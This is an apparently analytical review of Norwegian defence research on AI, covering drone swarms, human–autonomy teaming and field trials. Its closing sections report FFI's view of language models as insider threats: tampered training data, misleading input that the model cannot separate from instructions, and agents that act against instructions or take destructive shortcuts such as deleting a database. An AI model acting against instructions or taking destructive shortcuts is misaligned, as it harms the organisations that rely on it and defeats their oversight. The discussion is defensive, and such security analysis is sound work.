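Four of the twelve earlier measures are missing from the list: revising older strategies, the central unit for the whole sector, forums for sharing experience and the separate budget for experiments. The agency could not set up a unit for the whole sector on its own. The missing budget is harder to understand, because funding was one of the clearest problems in the interviews. A separate budget matters less, though, if the agency tries only cheap projects.

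### How far the findings reach

At the end of 2021 the two organisations had about 4,000 full-time equivalents, equal to roughly a third of the 2018 figure for all support functions. The study does not assess operational units, some of which already used AI. Some of its findings are more likely than others to apply to the whole defence sector. Yearly budgets, the investment model and the difficulty of moving data between security levels affect many organisations, so similar problems probably exist elsewhere. Culture, trust in data and managers' knowledge can vary a great deal, and they differed even between these two organisations, which work closely together and use the same computer system. Waage and Hemnes recommend assessing more organisations and using broader surveys and samples of real data.

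They also recommend repeating such assessments regularly to track progress. That would be hard with the present colour scale, because a second team could not easily tell whether a new colour reflected a change in the organisation or in the assessors' judgement. A few simple measurements would help, such as the share of maintenance records that are complete or the number of weeks from a proposal to a security decision.

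### The new AI centre and research funding

The Armed Forces have since created a department for data and AI and are setting up a centre for applied AI, according to an undated article on the news site Nordic Defence Sector, based on their press release. They plan to invest at least one billion kroner over the long-term plan, or about 83 million a year if that means 2025–2036. The Cyber Defence will run the centre, which will initially be at Kjeller, close to FFI. The centre had ten employees when it was announced, and the Armed Forces intend to expand it as needed. It will gather expertise and develop practical solutions, leaving basic research to the universities.

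This resembles the central unit that FFI's researchers proposed in 2024, in that it gathers scarce specialists in one place and has funding beyond a single budget year. Nordic Defence Sector does not credit FFI with the idea, however, and mentions the institute only as a neighbour. The Armed Forces could easily have found the model elsewhere, since Waage and Hemnes took it from the American and British defence sectors and from civilian companies.

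However, Waage and Hemnes wanted the unit to help set standards and policy for AI across the whole sector, with enough authority to do so. The Armed Forces call the initiative cross-sectoral, but the Cyber Defence is part of the Armed Forces, while the Materiel Agency answers directly to the ministry. The announcement, as Nordic Defence Sector reports it, does not specify whether the centre can set rules for the agency. The Cyber Defence also has to build the capacity it lacked at the time of the 2022 interviews, and ten people can give only limited help to all the organisations that might ask for it.

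More funding for the data problem came on 2 December 2026, when the Research Council awarded 79 million kroner to five projects that will make it easier for the Armed Forces to use and share data (Nordmo, 2026, *79 millioner til forskning på bedre databruk i Forsvaret* [79 million for research on better use of data in the Armed Forces]). NTNU and the research institute SINTEF lead two projects each, and the University of Oslo leads the fifth. The Oslo project will develop models for sharing equipment data between the Armed Forces and their suppliers, and prepare for the secure use of AI in procurement. Nordmo writes that much of this information is still spread across different systems and formats. More than four years earlier, Materiel Agency employees had told FFI about incomplete data from suppliers.

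## What technical studies found about autonomous systems and language models

### Human–autonomy teaming

FFI's technical work includes design studies of human–autonomy teaming, in which at least one person and one autonomous system work together on a task. In *Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments*, Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal (2023) describe operating uncrewed vehicles as labour-intensive and warn that operators can become overloaded, especially when looking after several vehicles at once.

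Most control systems are also tightly coupled, which means that the control station, software and communications work with one type of vehicle and little else. A force with an underwater vehicle, an aerial drone and a ground vehicle may therefore need three control stations and three groups of trained operators. Data from the drone does not automatically reach the ground vehicle's operators, so someone has to pass it on. This slows joint operations, in which the Army, Navy and Air Force are supposed to act as one force.

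Stensrud and colleagues want Norway to develop a common control system, with agreed interfaces that every new vehicle must support. The US Army already uses portable common controllers built on smartphone-like technology, and NATO has restarted work on a shared standard. In its own research, FFI likewise uses almost the same autonomy software in test vehicles on land, under water and in the air. A small country can afford this more easily than three separate programmes, but a flaw in the shared software could affect every vehicle that uses it.

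A common controller does not settle who should do what. The researchers compare three ways of designing the teamwork:

- Levels of automation: designers decide in advance which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine, on a scale from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything.
- Mixed initiative: the person or the machine can take the lead, depending on the situation.
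- Coactive design: designers start from the ways in which the person and the machine depend on each other, so that each can follow what the other is doing and adjust to it.

A fixed division of tasks requires little communication and suits a predictable mission, such as surveillance in well-mapped coastal waters. It works less well in complex, fast-changing situations, because nobody can define all the roles beforehand. Coactive design should handle surprises better, but its constant exchange of information may be too slow for urgent tasks. The researchers therefore suggest combining the designs.

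In 2024 the research group applied this reasoning to a fighter pilot and a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft. In the group's example, an F-35 and its drones face an enemy's air defences. Adding radars, launchers and command posts makes the mission more complex, and varying the number of approaching enemy fighters makes it more dynamic.

The pilot and the drone could coordinate partly through a plan that gives the drone a route, a search pattern and a role before take-off. The drone can follow the plan with little radio contact as long as the situation matches it. The rest of the coordination would come from feedback, where the drone reports what it finds, the pilot changes the orders, and a route planner uses both to work out a new route. The drone could supply sensor data largely on its own, but the researchers want the pilot's side to check updated target data,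 because the pilot has to follow the rules on when forces may use weapons.

The researchers reasoned through these use cases but did not test the three designs against each other with pilots and drones. They recommend simulations and controlled experiments as the next step. Stensrud and colleagues conclude from a "quick evaluation" of FFI's own demonstrator that a system with several vehicles increases capacity without requiring more operators, but they give no figures for workload or mistakes.

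The advice can also be hard to follow, because it requires the most feedback in the most complex situations, when an enemy is often jamming the radio. An experiment would have to vary connection quality as well as the number of threats.

### Swarms in the Defence Analysis 2025

Skjelland and colleagues discuss the same combination of crewed aircraft and drones in the 2025 chapter on autonomy and swarms. A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their own movements and actions to carry out one order. The chapter deals mainly with air operations, but Skjelland and colleagues consider its reasoning relevant elsewhere too.

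Skjelland and colleagues call a drone autonomous when its functions are so advanced that nobody can test every possibility or foresee exactly what it will do. Other drones are remote-controlled by a person watching live video, or automatically follow a preset route. People still set the limits within which an autonomous drone makes decisions, and they can keep a person in the loop where the task requires it.

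Autonomy would let one person control more drones, because the drones would avoid collisions and handle the details themselves. Drones that only receive signals could keep working where jamming blocks satellite navigation, or where a radio transmission would reveal their position. Skjelland and colleagues add that a swarm can coordinate several kinds of equipment in time and space, which is difficult or impossible to do by remote control with today's technology.

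In this concept, the crews of the crewed aircraft decide what to engage, when, and with which weapons. The swarm then coordinates its own manoeuvres and the combined effect on the target. In principle this keeps the choice of target with people, which is the central issue in the debate on autonomous weapons, but the line may be harder to draw in practice. Suppose a crew orders an attack on a radar vehicle and the swarm finds two vehicles that fit the description. Choosing between them is a decision about what to attack, even though it comes up while the swarm is working out how to attack. The swarm would have to refer the choice to the crew, possibly over a poor connection, or break off.

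Skjelland and colleagues are inconsistent about how certain this future is. They first write that offensive air operations will "possibly" combine crewed aircraft and drones in this way, but conclude a page later that future operations will include swarms, which will be an important force multiplier for NATO. They present no test results in between to explain the firmer wording.

Today, the Armed Forces reduce the risk of accidents by separating crewed aircraft from drones and weapons in time or space. Training with a swarm could require them to share airspace at the same time, with pilots and ground crews close to armed autonomous drones. Skjelland and colleagues conclude that the Armed Forces will have to manage safety differently and reconsider how much risk to accept in peacetime. They do not propose a new limit, which would be difficult to set because, by their definition, nobody can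 test everything an autonomous drone might do.

They still want more testing under Norwegian conditions and with Norwegian forces, so that the Armed Forces learn both what they can do with autonomy and how an opponent might use it. Foreign results may not apply in Norway, partly because of the weather. At the Viking Fåvne trials in northern Norway, a representative told High North News that the week had provided good experience of "what works and what does not", and that winter tests would follow in which ice and strong winds affect the drones.

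FFI recently became Norway's first approved test and design organisation for military uncrewed aircraft, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norwegian Army invests in drone swarms*. FFI also develops swarm technology, so it may end up partly assessing itself, as in its advisory work.

Skjelland and colleagues also asked that the Norwegian government's planned drone strategy cover swarms and look far enough ahead to deal with autonomous vehicles. The government has since published its *Drone Strategy for the Defence Sector*, which stresses the need for flexible concepts and rapid innovation. Rapid innovation will be hard to combine with today's flight safety rules unless the Armed Forces change how they test.

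### Field trials and the 2019 judgement

FFI's researchers were more cautious a few years earlier. In *Den autonome framtid* (The autonomous future), Bruvoll, Geilhufe and colleagues (2019) judged that autonomous systems were not yet robust enough for most military operations because the surroundings were too complex and harsh. But they considered autonomy already highly relevant for the simplest tasks and environments. One example was a project to find sea mines without sending people into the minefield. They also pointed to advanced automation in missiles, missile defence and the F-35.

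FFI has since broadened its field trials. According to FFI, the yearly LandX experiment covered only situational awareness in 2020. The researchers added cooperation between crewed and uncrewed systems in 2021, military personnel and defences against drones in 2022, and weapons and other effectors in 2023. FFI's *LandX22* describes the 2022 experiment, which combined autonomous and remote-controlled systems in a possible future combat unit facing a mechanised attack. The researchers used one ground vehicle system to test autonomy and another to test teamwork with crewed vehicles. The broader trials show growing ambition but give little evidence of how often the systems work.

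Swarm technology is the closest to routine use. FFI has worked with the Norwegian company Six Robotics on Valkyrie, a software platform for autonomous drones. Rozouvan writes in *Norway's Defence Research Establishment reports progress in UAV swarm technology* that FFI's research manager Rikke Seehuus reported "significant progress" in how surveillance and attack drones share information within a swarm. Several Army units have tried the system, first the Telemark Battalion and later the land forces in Finnmark. The Army tested it with two types of Norwegian-made drone in late 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Norwegian Army reveals UAVs integrated into Valkyrie swarming system for latest testing*.

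In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, Solem, who speaks about the Army's drone programme, calls it a myth that uncrewed systems need few people. He says every drone in Ukraine has its own operator, whereas a swarm gives each operator more sensors and effectors. The Army plans to buy in small batches to keep up with changes in the technology, which is sensible because the delivered swarm is an early version. The purchase shows that the Army finds the technology worth trying. To show that swarms reduce the number of people needed, the Army would have to count everyone involved, including those who maintain, transport and launch the drones.

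In 2026, Norway and Sweden carried out what was then the largest test of uncrewed military vehicles in Norway. Forskning.no's *Disse robotene skal bryte gjennom fiendens linjer* (2026) (These robots will break through enemy lines), a September article that FFI produced and paid for, describes the scenario. Uncrewed ground vehicles had to break through enemy lines so that the last one, a remote-controlled Swedish lorry, could get past. Surveillance and attack drones helped them find and fight threats on the way. FFI's drone researchers played the enemy and tried to stop the vehicles with their own drones, which dropped tennis balls instead of grenades.

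The participants, who included the Norwegian Army's Combat Lab and the Swedish Army, were testing technology, not tactics. They ran eight ground vehicles at the same time, but people remote-controlled all the vehicles and drones from a command post. The trial therefore didn't test whether the vehicles can operate on their own, and it provides little evidence for or against the 2019 judgement, which concerned autonomous systems.

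Remotely controlled vehicles also depend on a connection to their operators, a weakness that autonomy is supposed to remove. Skjelland and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare in Ukraine has been effective against many kinds of drones. The most useful results from the trial would be how many operators the eight vehicles needed, how often they lost contact and how often a vehicle got stuck. If each vehicle needs its own operator, adding vehicles mainly keeps soldiers out of danger and does not reduce the number of people needed.

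The trial was one of several that year. In February, the European Defence Agency demonstrated uncrewed combat vehicles at Rena, according to FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*. FFI coordinated the Norwegian demonstration and, with the defence company Kongsberg, contributed a weapon station and a drone radar on an Estonian vehicle.

Better evidence may come from Viking Ymer, a November exercise in which the King's Guard and the Telemark Battalion fought each other. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norwegian Army tests drone lessons in battalion exercise Viking Ymer* (2026) reports that the Army Weapons School used the fully instrumented exercise to study new technology, including driverless supply vehicles. An opposing battalion has its own plans and can exploit weaknesses that a demonstration would not reveal, and the instruments give researchers more reliable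 data than the participants' impressions.

The clearest progress has been in getting several drones to work together and in operating several vehicles at once. These findings don't make the 2019 judgement wrong for its time, or show that autonomous systems are now robust enough for most operations. Showing robustness would require repeated tests in bad weather, under jamming and against an active opponent, with failures counted.

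### Language models as insider threats

Language models raise a similar problem because nobody can fully predict what they will do. FFI researchers presented the main findings of a forthcoming report on AI security at the institute's breakfast meeting on 10 November 2026. Rognsvåg, who covered the meeting for the developer news site kode24 and saw a summary of the report, lists three basic problems.

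First, nobody can fully know what a model has learned. Developers train it on far more text than they can read, and someone who tampers with the training could add unwanted behaviour. Second, the input can mislead a model while it is in use, because language models have no firm separation between instructions to follow and data to process. Third, the output is not fully reliable. A model can make things up, misunderstand information or take an unwanted shortcut to finish a task.

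These problems matter most when the model is an agent, meaning it can carry out tasks such as changing files as well as answer questions. FFI researcher Johan Vik Mathisen says organisations should regard language models as insider threats. Like an employee or other insider, an agent already has legitimate access and can therefore do damage without breaking in.

Mathisen adds that the models are insider threats "in function, not in intention". Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal without specifying how. The model may then act against explicit instructions. An agent that deletes a database as a shortcut causes the same loss as an employee who deletes it out of spite, and the organisation needs protection against both. His argument rests on the combination of unreliable actions and a lack of control, so it does not depend on whether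 a model can have intentions.

He also stresses that a system is secure only if the model behaves safely every time, because deleting a database once is enough to do serious damage. If each action has a small probability *p* of causing serious damage, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such event in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented risk of one in 10,000 per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 63 per cent chance of causing serious damage within ten days, so an error rate that looks excellent in a short test can be unacceptable in daily use.

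FFI's researchers recommend several layers of protection that isolate the model, restrict its access and the flow of information, and monitor and test its behaviour. Each restriction makes an agent safer but limits what it can do; one that can only read files, for example, can do much less. Mathisen also concedes that the most useful tool for judging one model's actions is currently another language model, which is itself fallible.

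The assessment concerns language models and does not apply equally to all AI. A specialised model that finds ships in satellite images can make mistakes, but it takes no written instructions and cannot delete a database. FFI's research director Trygve Sparr describes it as a long-term goal for AI and automated methods to be able to analyse every data stream in the Armed Forces. The distinction will matter more if that happens, because each task given to a language model would send more of the Armed Forces' information through systems that FFI says nobody should fully trust.

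### Software development and the press response

At the same meeting, Sparr cited FFI's own tests to support his view that developers have to rely on AI tools. He said the tests show that inexperienced people can now do in days what used to take experienced developers months. He thought they might also be able to do things that only experts could do before.

This is a far larger gain than the time savings FFI's employees reported from Copilot, and even a much smaller one would matter to a sector that lacks developers. Sparr did not give the number of participants, the tasks or how FFI judged the results. He also compared novices today with experts in the past, so the figure does not measure how much faster experts have become. A fuller account would compare the finished programs for errors, security holes and ease of maintenance, and include the time spent checking them.

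FFI's advice from the meeting to use AI tools but distrust them is consistent, just as a company can employ people without letting them approve their own payments. But if nobody can trust a model's output, someone has to review the code it writes, and novices are least able to do so. The gain from AI tools may therefore depend on having enough experienced developers to review what novices produce.

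Press coverage focused on the warning. The headline of Rognsvåg's article is that FFI uses AI but regards it as an insider threat, and the article also gives developers practical security advice. Its introduction sums up the findings as AI being impossible to trust, which is a broader claim than one about language models. *Mener KI må behandles som en innsidetrussel* (Believes AI must be treated as an insider threat), by Nejad (2026) on the news site Digi.no, quotes Mathisen as saying that the models are not "predictably controllable". He warned that they can act against instructions even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

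Digi.no also prominently quoted another FFI researcher, Håvard Tveit Ihle, as saying that people are trying to make AI models smarter than themselves and that this is "very, very dangerous". Ihle's warning is about where the technology is heading. Mathisen's case for safeguards holds even if models never become that capable, because a model far less capable than a person can also delete a database.

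The German defence news site hartpunkt reported on the trial with Sweden on 11 September, two weeks before FFI's own article appeared on Forskning.no. *Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026) (Drone warfare), the hartpunkt article, presents the trial as a test of ground vehicles and aerial drones working together.

The full report on AI security was still to come on 11 November 2026, and it will give outside experts more to assess. The most useful addition would be measurements of how often models act against instructions in tasks like the Armed Forces' own, and how much each safeguard reduces the damage.
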